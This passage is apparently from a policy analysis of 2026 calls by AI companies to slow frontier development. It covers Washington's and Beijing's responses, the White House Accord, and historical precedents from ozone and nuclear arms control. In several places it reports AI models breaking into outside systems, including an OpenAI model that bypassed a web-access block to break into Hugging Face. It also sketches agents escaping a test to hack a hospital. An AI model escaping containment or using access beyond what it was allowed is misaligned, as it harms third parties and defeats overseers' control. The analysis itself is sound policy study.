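His own numbers show why he wants both. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, and the current average lead would give them seven months if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. For a year or two, either the lead has to grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic asked for in May, or Chinese developers have to slow down as well. They might do so without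 an agreement if they mostly imitate American models. With a seven-month lead over the imitating rival from the earlier example, American companies at half speed would gain about 17 months. But nobody knows how much Chinese developers imitate.

### Assurance, a safe promise or protection?

There are three common readings of why companies ask for oversight. A company may sincerely want assurance that its rivals will hold back too. It may be making a safe promise, one that costs nothing until somebody else acts. Or it may be asking for rules that protect the companies already in front. These motives would lead to different behavior:

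| Motive | Before others act | When a binding rule is close | The rule it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | Opens itself to checks first | Supports it, even at some cost | Binds the company as tightly as its rivals |
| Safe promise | Changes nothing | Finds fault with it, or offers something weaker | Is vague, or depends on someone else |
| Protection | Adopts what it can easily afford | Supports it if rivals would suffer more | Matches its current practice |

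Anthropic promised to let in evaluators before anyone else acted, and it had started working with them by November. Puel describes this as the first time a laboratory committed to unilateral measures, though he considers the measures modest. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators, in a reply quoted by the blogger Manton Reece. Anthropic's later decision to delay a model by about six weeks also suggests that its promise was not a purely safe one to make.

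The July letter looks more like a safe promise, since it committed no signatory or company to anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence could easily destroy humanity, accused the letter of soft-pedaling the danger. He thought the public would take its phrase about "emerging risks" to mean escaped models that hack companies, while signatories could privately mean extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous and defended it as the way to get so many people to sign. In a similarly loose endorsement, OpenAI said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

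Still, asking for verification tools is reasonable for people who don't know when they will need them. Leicht and Singer call the tools essential and say the science behind them is in its infancy. If companies wait until a slowdown is urgent, nobody will be able to check that one is happening. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave this reason for signing and added that the tools might never be needed.

A company's lobbying is the best evidence of what it wants from a binding rule. Hashim judged Anthropic's October draft bill much weaker than an existing bipartisan one, which is what one would expect if the company were making a safe promise or seeking protection. Amodei's November essay points the other way. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that compliance should not shield companies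 from lawsuits. A company that wanted protection would be unlikely to volunteer for fifty sets of state rules and continued liability. But the October draft was a bill and the essay is an outline, so I would trust the essay more once Anthropic lobbies for a bill that contains those terms.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the fullest case that developers ask for oversight to protect their own business. He believes that Amodei, unlike Altman or Elon Musk, means what he writes. But he argues that every proposal in the September plan benefits Anthropic, because the company is asking the government to make everyone else adopt practices that Anthropic already follows. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering, which went ahead in November.

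Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter only because the government requires them and can impose huge fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn for similar work, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before that company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

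Amodei asked governments to make evaluators compulsory and included them in his outline for legislation, which would give them the government backing Karpf wants. But neither request settles who pays the evaluators or whether they can later work for the company they checked. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic has argued for regulation even when people accused it of hype or of trying to capture the regulators.

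Pacing can protect a leader even if the leader is sincere. If two companies are three months apart and both then move at the same slower speed, the follower never catches up. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, agrees that the call may be sincere and adds that the leading companies would gain time to reduce the overhangs that fast progress has created. (An overhang usually means abilities that models already have but that people do not yet use.)

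If leading companies wanted oversight only to protect their position, the companies that trail should object. Musk, who runs one of the trailing companies, publicly agreed with Amodei, but his staff did not sign the July letter. Staff at Meta, which also trails, signed it in substantial numbers. Anthropic's high share of signatories could reflect either self-protection or caution, because the company was a leader in the race and was also founded to be careful.

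I think a wish for assurance best explains Anthropic's embedded evaluators, and a safe promise best explains OpenAI's record before 2026. Protection fits both companies to some degree. In a domestic deal, however, the trailing companies are a bigger worry than a selfish leader. They have more reason to leave, while a leader that profits from a frozen ranking has a strong reason to keep the deal. In the third step, China is in the same position as the trailing companies.

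### A deal with China and a lead over it

Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety and to stay behind in AI. His September essay opposed selling China advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the essay also called for tougher action against chip smugglers and against the use of foreign data centers to get around export controls. In November he backed three bills on export controls.

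In Putnam's model, constituents compare a deal with no deal. Without this deal, American chip controls stay in place, and American companies slow down by no more than their lead. With it, the chip controls still stay in place, but Chinese developers also slow down, and China has to let outsiders check that they have. In return, American companies can slow down for longer, and a disaster becomes less likely. Beijing would accept these terms only if it greatly feared a disaster. The most obvious way for Washington to make the deal more attractive is to loosen chip controls, which Amodei rules out.

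Anthropic argues in the May paper that a lead makes safety easier, because when Chinese companies are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models without proper testing and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also says that talks with China are most promising when America has a large advantage, because this gives America influence. As evidence that Chinese developers have been less careful, it notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

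The point about pressure is convincing for the leader but barely covers the follower. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, when C (how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat) is 2, a very large lead lets the leader hold back alone, but the follower still races. A moderate lead is worse than none because both states race, whereas level states that trust each other can both pause. Anthropic's paper also gives no example of a rival that became more cooperative because it fell further behind.

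Alex Amadori objects to the coalition of democracies itself, responding to the June essay in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that everyone will still have to cut corners if democracies band together to get the lead on superintelligence. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance has to extend beyond one coalition, and it proposes starting a UN process on verification. Amodei could reply that a coalition is at least possible now and that his third step goes beyond it. That is a good reply as long as the second step doesn't make the third harder.

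The language of Amodei's plan might make cooperation with China harder. Three days before his September essay appeared, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. In the essay, Amodei agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, calls it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after being described this way. The letter cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. The study measured the public's opinions, not leaders', but leaders need the public's consent.

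Chinese commentators noticed the tension immediately. Stan quotes Xiang Ligang, a technology policy observer, as saying that Amodei accepts that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that experts in China saw both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals to do so as aimed at containing China. The article and both interviews come from the Global Times, a state newspaper, so they mainly show what the authorities were willing to print, but the validity of the complaint doesn't depend on its source.

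Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as deciding national security. If Chinese officials believe this, they will treat Anthropic's proposals as moves by the American state, and the company will lose any advantage it had as a private party that could suggest things governments can't.

The essay may need its hawkish parts to get a hearing in Washington. Three days after it appeared, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its edge over China. A plan that offered Beijing better chips would have immediately faced the same objection. Amodei's promise to keep the chip controls makes restraint acceptable to more people in Congress and the administration, but less attractive to the people in Beijing who would have to agree to the third step.

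## How did Washington and Beijing respond to the 2026 calls to slow down?

Between September 12 and early December 2026, Washington and Beijing both responded to the companies that had asked for a slower pace. Putnam's theory can explain almost any response after the fact, so it helps to ask at each step what someone using it would have expected beforehand.

### September 12: agreement that needs nobody's consent

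Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. A few days later, on a Saturday, Amodei published his essay. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with Amodei in social media posts. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four largest American developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

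Rivals can agree this fast when agreement takes only a social media post, which no board, court or legislature has to ratify. Carrying out the slowdown was harder. No foreign government was pressing for it the way Washington had pressed for a German stimulus in 1978, so a reader of Putnam would have expected the companies to fail unless Trump already wanted what they wanted.

Altman told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026). Putnam allows for this kind of appeal to a leader's self-interest, since a chief negotiator also cares about his own standing.

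The calls to slow down came at a financial cost to some of the people who made them. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in the following days, and Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

### September 14: two refusals and a warning

Trump responded two days after the essay, writing that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On the same day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI.

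Guo's reply fits Putnam's warning about pressure from an adversary. The American proposal came with a promise to keep chip controls, so a spokesman was unlikely to welcome it even if his superiors shared the worry behind it.

Some Chinese officials did share the fear. Also on September 14, the day a Chinese diplomat dismissed it, the standards committee TC260 published its framework, whose warning about self-improving AI expressed much of the same fear. A two-level reading easily explains the difference, because the diplomat and the committee were addressing different audiences. It also suggests that outsiders should not take the Foreign Ministry's reply as a full account of what Chinese officials think.

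### The state visit and what forecasters expected of it

Xi was due at the White House on September 24, and several institutions published forecasts beforehand. On September 14, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose title continues "Don't count them out either". In a September 15 piece for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thought competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) advised readers to "expect little agreement". Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement unlikely but saw an opening for narrower cooperation on the worst dangers.

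| Forecast | What the forecasters expected | What had happened by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, September 14 | Probably no slowdown, but some chance of one | No slowdown |
| Martin, September 15 | Company incentives make a slowdown unlikely | No joint slowdown, but OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed models |
| Lewis and colleagues, September 21 | Little agreement | A hotline for AI incidents |
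| Campbell, September 22 | No sweeping deal, perhaps a narrow one | A hotline for AI incidents |

All four forecasts held up, but they were safe ones, since two governments that had both rejected an idea were unlikely to adopt it ten days later. Martin's is the most useful to check because Martin gave a reason for it, which was that companies that slow down lose money in the markets. Investors did punish the sector in September, but Anthropic's shares rose after it delayed its next model in November, so the reason has less support so far than the forecast.

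The hotline is about what one would expect from a leader who wants a result without a ratification fight. It needs no vote in Congress, and no company has to give up anything. It is also less demanding than any of the three levels of agreement that Amodei had described, as summarized in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest was a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next was testing before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest was a speed limit on systems that build their own successors. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles and left each side its deterrent.

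A hotline could still be worth having. If an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese officials might take it for an attack, and a quick call could persuade them that it was an accident. The hotline would help only if American officials learned of the escape in time, and they would usually have to learn of it from the company.

Analysts saw little change in the larger picture. The Atlantic Council's *What did (and didn't) happen at the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) listed both changes and unresolved matters, and the leaders were due to meet again before the end of the year. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) described AI as a risk the two countries share, but one overshadowed by competition.

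### The White House Accord

Five days after the visit, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The list does not include anyone from Microsoft or Amazon, which both develop their own models.

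The Accord runs to two pages, one of them for the signatures. It calls for four layers of checks at every company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including dangers involving hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix what goes wrong.
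3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them.

Companies should also keep their models from breaking into outside systems, as models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently done. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards.

The Accord's measures have no legal force, though it leaves open that Congress or regulators may one day turn them into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The vice president also spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

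The signatories did not have to change much. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that they had already adopted several of the practices and that such controls do not always work. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The four developers whose leaders had just endorsed a slower pace were all present, as was the president whose help they had asked for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", as if the matter were closed.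 Trump also backed more data centers that day, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

Around the same time, Trump rejected the other half of the request, which was to work with China on AI safety. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), published on October 2, reported that he did so despite progress at the summit.

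### What the companies asked for and what they got

By early December the administration's answers to the July letter and to Amodei's essay looked like this:

| Request | Response from the administration |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with lasting access like that of employees, required by law | A voluntary promise by six companies to hire an external auditor |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings among the companies, with each setting its own minimum standards |
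| Legal cover for rivals to discuss a slowdown | Dismissed |
| Limits on the speed of unchecked progress | Nothing in the Accord |
| American support for international work on pacing tools | Nothing in the Accord |
| Coordination with China | A hotline, and a refusal to work together on safety |

Trump accepted audits at home and declined joint limits with China. Both choices make sense for a leader who avoids ratification fights. The audits were a voluntary promise, which needs no votes, and companies that had already volunteered for outside checks could hardly object to promising them again. Joint limits would have needed Beijing's consent, and Trump would have had to defend them against opponents of a moratorium such as House Speaker Mike Johnson.

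But Trump may just dislike limits on AI, a simpler explanation that gives the same result. Two-level theory is most useful when a leader wants a deal and constituents stop him, which is hard to see here. Most voters in the polls wanted more restraint, and the companies with the most to lose had asked for some. Trump, the chief negotiator, was the one refusing, as Wilson was in 1919, though nobody has yet counted Senate votes for an AI slowdown.

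The companies' failure is also a little awkward for the theory, which gives concentrated interests the advantage at home, since few interests are more concentrated than those of four frontier developers. One possible explanation is that the industry wasn't united. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to build faster, and Leading the Future was spending its donors' money to oppose regulation. Another possible explanation is that the companies had the wrong messenger, since Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters.

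### December 3: dates for the auditors

The Accord had no deadlines for its first two months. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 its leaders met the six companies and set deadlines. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

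The dates make the Accord more concrete, or "add heft" to it, as a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) put it. But auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), and the pledges remain voluntary. Oddly, each company will hire its auditor a month before it has to settle the standards that the auditor would check, and the company writes those standards itself.

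This is much less than Amodei had in mind. His evaluators would work inside the company on an ongoing basis, with offices, badges and company laptops. An auditor could work the same way, but could also be a firm that visits once a year.

The timing may be partly due to the next Congress, which Democrats will control from January. An administration that can point to auditors already at work will find it easier to argue that a binding law is unnecessary. This motive is a guess, but two-level game theory gives a reason to look for it, since the voluntary dates fall just as control of Congress changes.

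### Beijing in November

After September, the strongest Chinese warnings about AI risk appeared in documents for a Chinese audience. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, on the practical challenges of governing AI globally warned that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

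If American pressure had only hardened Chinese opinion, the Party's main journal, *Qiushi*, would have had no reason to print the same fear two months later. Guo's and *Qiushi*'s statements are consistent if Chinese leaders object to Amodei's terms and his lead but take the danger seriously.

But the essay is weak evidence that Beijing would accept limits. It may be making a case for the global governance arrangements China prefers, in which Washington has no interest. In February, the American delegation at an AI summit in India had promoted "the rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). So the Chinese government wants global rules without an American-led slowdown, and the American government wants neither. An offer to limit Chinese AI training would be stronger evidence than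 any essay, but Beijing has not made one in public.

### Did development slow?

Public models kept improving quickly through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then scored 70 percent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The best models had scored under 1 percent on the test in March. Musk, who had backed a slower pace in September, predicted on November 10 that his company's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Opus 5.5 within two or three months.

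METR published the most careful measurement on November 20. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached as much as 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025, which works out to a doubling roughly every 4.2 months. That comparison is rough because METR has moved to harder tasks, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

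It couldn't show one yet, for two reasons. The first is that the measurements are noisy. In the little over two months from September 12 to November 20, a 20-hour horizon would have grown to about 31 hours at METR's rate, or about 25 hours at half that rate. METR's margin of error for a single model has usually been much wider than that difference.

The second is the lag between building a model and releasing it. Companies had probably finished most of the work on their November models before Amodei published his essay. If a company began to hold back in mid-September, its releases would start to show it in early 2027. The same lag that lets a rival cheat unnoticed in Fudenberg and Koh's model also hides restraint.

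The companies' reports about themselves therefore matter more for now, and two companies have reported delays. In September, OpenAI delayed training its strongest models, and in November, Anthropic delayed its next model by about six weeks.

These delays are real but small. Six weeks is about a fifth of the average American lead over Chinese models. Each company made its own decision without making it conditional on the other's, and the Accord required neither delay. A domestic deal would also have to include Google, Meta and SpaceX.

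Despite the calls to slow down, AI companies kept seeking investment. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI introduced new products, including a personal assistant. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, according to Basu, who also describes a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks". Companies that raise this much mostly spend it on computing power, which would make a later slowdown more expensive.

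### Why the calls did not lead to a joint slowdown

Officials and companies most often cite fear of China as the explanation. If it were the main one, the administration should have preferred a verifiable limit that also bound China to one that bound only Americans. Trump showed no interest in either. The White House had also rejected global governance seven months before the companies asked for help, so that rejection can't have been a response to their plan. The record weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out, because an official who thought China would cheat on any agreement might still refuse to discuss one.

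A general dislike of regulation fits the dates better. The G20 countries, including China and Russia, also endorsed a nonbinding American text in 2026, the Carolina Principles, which favors light rules and discourages new regulators. The two governments' win-sets overlapped on these points.

Commercial interest explains the companies' behavior fairly well. They agreed to inexpensive measures and kept launching products, and the Accord required nothing that would reduce their sales. The president also has an economic reason to avoid a slowdown. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of American GDP next year, so a slowdown at a handful of companies would hurt the wider economy. Still, OpenAI gave up a public offering this year and delayed training, and a company that cared only about money would have had little reason to do so unless it feared another scandal.

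Perhaps nobody slowed down much because nobody had agreed on what slowing down meant. The executives endorsed a slower pace on September 12 but did not say how much slower. Amodei described the goal as going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". If Grok 5 overtakes Opus 5.5 in January, Musk will not have broken any specific promise.

The record does not show whether commercial interest or the missing definition explains the companies' response, since either would have led them to express support and then choose their own short delays. To test this, someone would have to propose a measurable limit, such as a cap on the growth of training compute or a fixed wait before a new model may help build the next one. If companies refused it, that would show that the missing definition was never the obstacle. The roadmaps due on December 31 will not provide this test because they cover controls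 on how models behave, and no commitment in the Accord requires companies to report how fast their models are improving.

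## What do earlier cases show about restraint at home under pressure from abroad?

Nobody has yet tried a measurable limit on AI development, so evidence on how one would hold up has to come from other fields. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks AI resembles nuclear weapons in that it might kill everyone, and pollution in that limiting it would cost money in the short term.

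### Ozone, 1974–1990

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont was the largest producer, with more than half of US capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

DuPont fought CFC regulation and lost, partly because its customers acted before Congress did. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other brands followed. Federal agencies then moved to phase out most CFC aerosols, but European governments rejected the American approach and their producers continued as before. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that American producers lost 20 percent of the world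 market because of the aerosol limits.

American AI companies fear the same result from a slowdown at home. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a lobby against them rather than asking for worldwide rules. A few years later, after the Reagan administration had lost interest and scientists had lowered their estimates of the damage, DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

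In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer, two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would deplete ozone in almost every scenario they tried. One of them believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont backed a worldwide limit, arguing that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". It added that substitutes could be on sale in about five years, given the right incentives.

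The substitutes would cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so nobody would buy them while CFCs remained legal. DuPont had earned little from its main CFCs since the late 1970s, and it expected better margins on chemicals that few other companies could make. Refrigerator makers could absorb the cost, since the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's price. DuPont also preferred a compromise among governments to whatever the EPA might do alone. It wanted 20 to 30 years for the change, while the EPA wanted ten.

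Putnam's theory explains the last point well. Without an international deal, DuPont had come to face a tougher American law, so the threat of regulation at home enlarged the American win-set in the negotiations.

In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required members to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by 1999. Its original trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4*, penalized countries that stayed out. Members had to ban CFC imports from outsiders within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later ban imports of products containing CFCs. They also had to discourage exports to outsiders of the technology for making CFCs. Members could exempt an outsider that kept to the limits and reported its data.

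*International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) explains how a trade ban changes a country's choice about joining a treaty. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out but loses 0.1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. If the treaty has 20 members, the country loses only 2 in trade and stays out, but if it has 40, the country loses 4 and joins. Once membership passes 30, every country like it wants to join, much as companies in the assurance game want to slow down once they expect the others to.

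Barrett (2008) notes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its ban on trade with non-members. The threat was credible because the ban would also have stopped CFC production from moving to non-members. In 1990 rich countries added a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, and members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000.

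DuPont got less than it had hoped for. Congress taxed the extra profits that scarcity brought to CFC producers and restricted some of the substitutes. Electronics companies began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them, without waiting for DuPont's new product. An AI company that supports a global rule because it expects to profit should also expect legislators to tighten the rule afterwards.

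The ozone case most resembles AI in that limits at home gave companies a reason to want limits abroad. The resemblance is weakest on substitutes, because DuPont could sell a more expensive chemical to the same customers, while an AI company that slowed down would mostly be selling older models. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists scientific consensus, available alternatives and help for poorer countries among the conditions behind the Montreal Protocol's success, and warns that AI moves faster and involves more kinds of actors.

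The trade ban doesn't transfer easily to AI either. The obvious equivalent is denying access to advanced chips, which the United States already does to China. Montreal's penalty applied only to countries that neither joined nor complied. Chip restrictions that China would face whether or not it slowed down give it no reason to slow down.

### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests. Fear of fallout was spreading around the world, and President Eisenhower wanted to stop testing too. But the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

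On August 22, 1958, Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing for a year if the Soviets and the British did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would open on October 31. All three countries hurried through more tests in September and October and then stopped, although they had signed no treaty and the monitoring posts were still only a proposal.

The halt in nuclear testing lasted 34 months. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe American generals and weapons laboratories pressing their president to resume tests, and Soviet generals pressing their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to do the same. By contrast, Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, finds no strong lobbying for tests from Britain's military or atomic scientists.

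The Berlin Wall went up in August 1961, and on September 1 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, a day after announcing that it would. It set off about 50 explosions in quick succession, according to the University of Groningen's *Approaches toward world peace*. Kennedy, by then president, responded with underground tests two weeks later but waited until the following April to test in the atmosphere.

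American intelligence analysts quickly wrote a secret assessment, which the Office of the Historian has since published as *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961). They thought Moscow had probably decided in late July, to satisfy its generals and to frighten the West over Berlin, but had been preparing test sites for many months beforehand. They also thought Soviet leaders had spent the spring expecting the Americans to resume first and take the blame. The analysts couldn't say whether the Soviets had tested in secret during the moratorium.

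The nuclear test moratorium banned explosions but not preparations for them, so the side that had prepared gained a head start when it ended. Similarly, during a pause in large AI training runs, a developer could gather data, improve its algorithms and build data centers, then begin a much larger run on the day the pause ended. Finke raises this problem for any AI agreement with a fixed end date. A dispute that had little to do with testing also helped to end the moratorium, and a crisis over Taiwan could do the same to an AI pause.

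AI training is harder to monitor than atmospheric nuclear testing, though. Such tests are impossible to hide, so Khrushchev had to break the moratorium openly. A developer that quietly resumed training might go unnoticed until it released a model.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

Negotiators kept trying for a complete test ban but could not agree on inspections. The Americans first wanted about 20 visits a year to check suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union, and by early 1963 Kennedy would have accepted five or six. Khrushchev would allow two or three at most. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position", so he had a reason to keep them out even if he never meant to cheat. A Chinese laboratory might similarly refuse outside evaluators because they would see how few chips it had or how much it relied on distillation.

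In July 1963 the negotiators dropped the proposed ban on underground tests, which they couldn't agree how to verify. The new treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. That removed the need for inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The negotiators finished in less than two weeks, after five years of failed talks.

Kennedy still needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could have cost him those votes. In April they had argued that only energetic testing "in all environments" could keep America ahead. They supported the treaty once the White House accepted their conditions, known as safeguards, which covered continued testing and better monitoring of other countries. On September 24 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

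The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty largely ended the fallout from American and Soviet tests, which had frightened the public. The two countries' arms race continued, because underground testing became routine. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. Kennedy had hoped the treaty would isolate China, and he told his envoy to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese nuclear program, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

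An AI agreement could copy the approach by limiting only what outsiders can see, such as the size of data centers or the release of models, and leaving the rest to the companies. That would be enough for some dangers. A rule about releases, for example, would deal with much of the risk that criminals will use a new model for hacking. But recursive self-improvement would happen out of sight inside a company's data centers, so an agreement modeled on the 1963 treaty could leave the most dangerous work legal.

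### SALT II, 1979–1986

In June 1979 President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty from the second round of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II). It set equal ceilings on both sides' long-range nuclear forces, including a combined limit of 1,320 on launchers for missiles with multiple warheads and bombers carrying cruise missiles.

Carter had difficulty with senators because they thought he was too eager to cut weapons. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) models this problem. Most senators can't judge whether the other side will comply. They know that a dovish president might want the cuts even if the other side cheated, so his assurances do little to persuade them. He needs the endorsement of a hawk who understands the subject, and the hawk can demand a concession in return, usually military spending on things the treaty doesn't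 cover. The paper calls this concession the ratification premium. President Nixon, a hawk, had conceded little to win support for the first SALT agreements in 1972, which passed the Senate 88–2, because he already wanted the weapons he promised in return.

Carter approached Senator Henry Jackson, whose support had been crucial to the 1963 treaty, and the Republican leader, Howard Baker. Both turned him down. Senator Sam Nunn was willing to bargain, and asked for defense spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter resisted through the autumn, then announced an increase of about 4 percent on December 12.

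In 1979, a dispute over a Soviet brigade in Cuba delayed the Senate hearings on the SALT II treaty, but a committee still approved it 9–6 in November. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December, and President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate. Dan Caldwell, a political scientist quoted by Kreps and colleagues, concludes that the Senate would have ratified it in mid to late August. The treaty's limits had not changed since then, but senators trusted the Soviets less.

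The United States and the Soviet Union largely observed the SALT II treaty even though it was never ratified. Reagan thought it flawed, but he announced in 1982 that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed "equal restraint", as he recalled in a later statement (Reagan Library, 1986). As new bombers carrying cruise missiles entered service, the Pentagon dismantled aging Poseidon submarines to stay under the treaty's limit. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* complained in December 1985 that America was obeying an unratified agreement as if it were law.

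Reagan accused the Soviets of violations in 1984 and 1985. In May 1986 he announced that he would no longer be guided by the SALT limits. That November a 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles put the United States over the ceiling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

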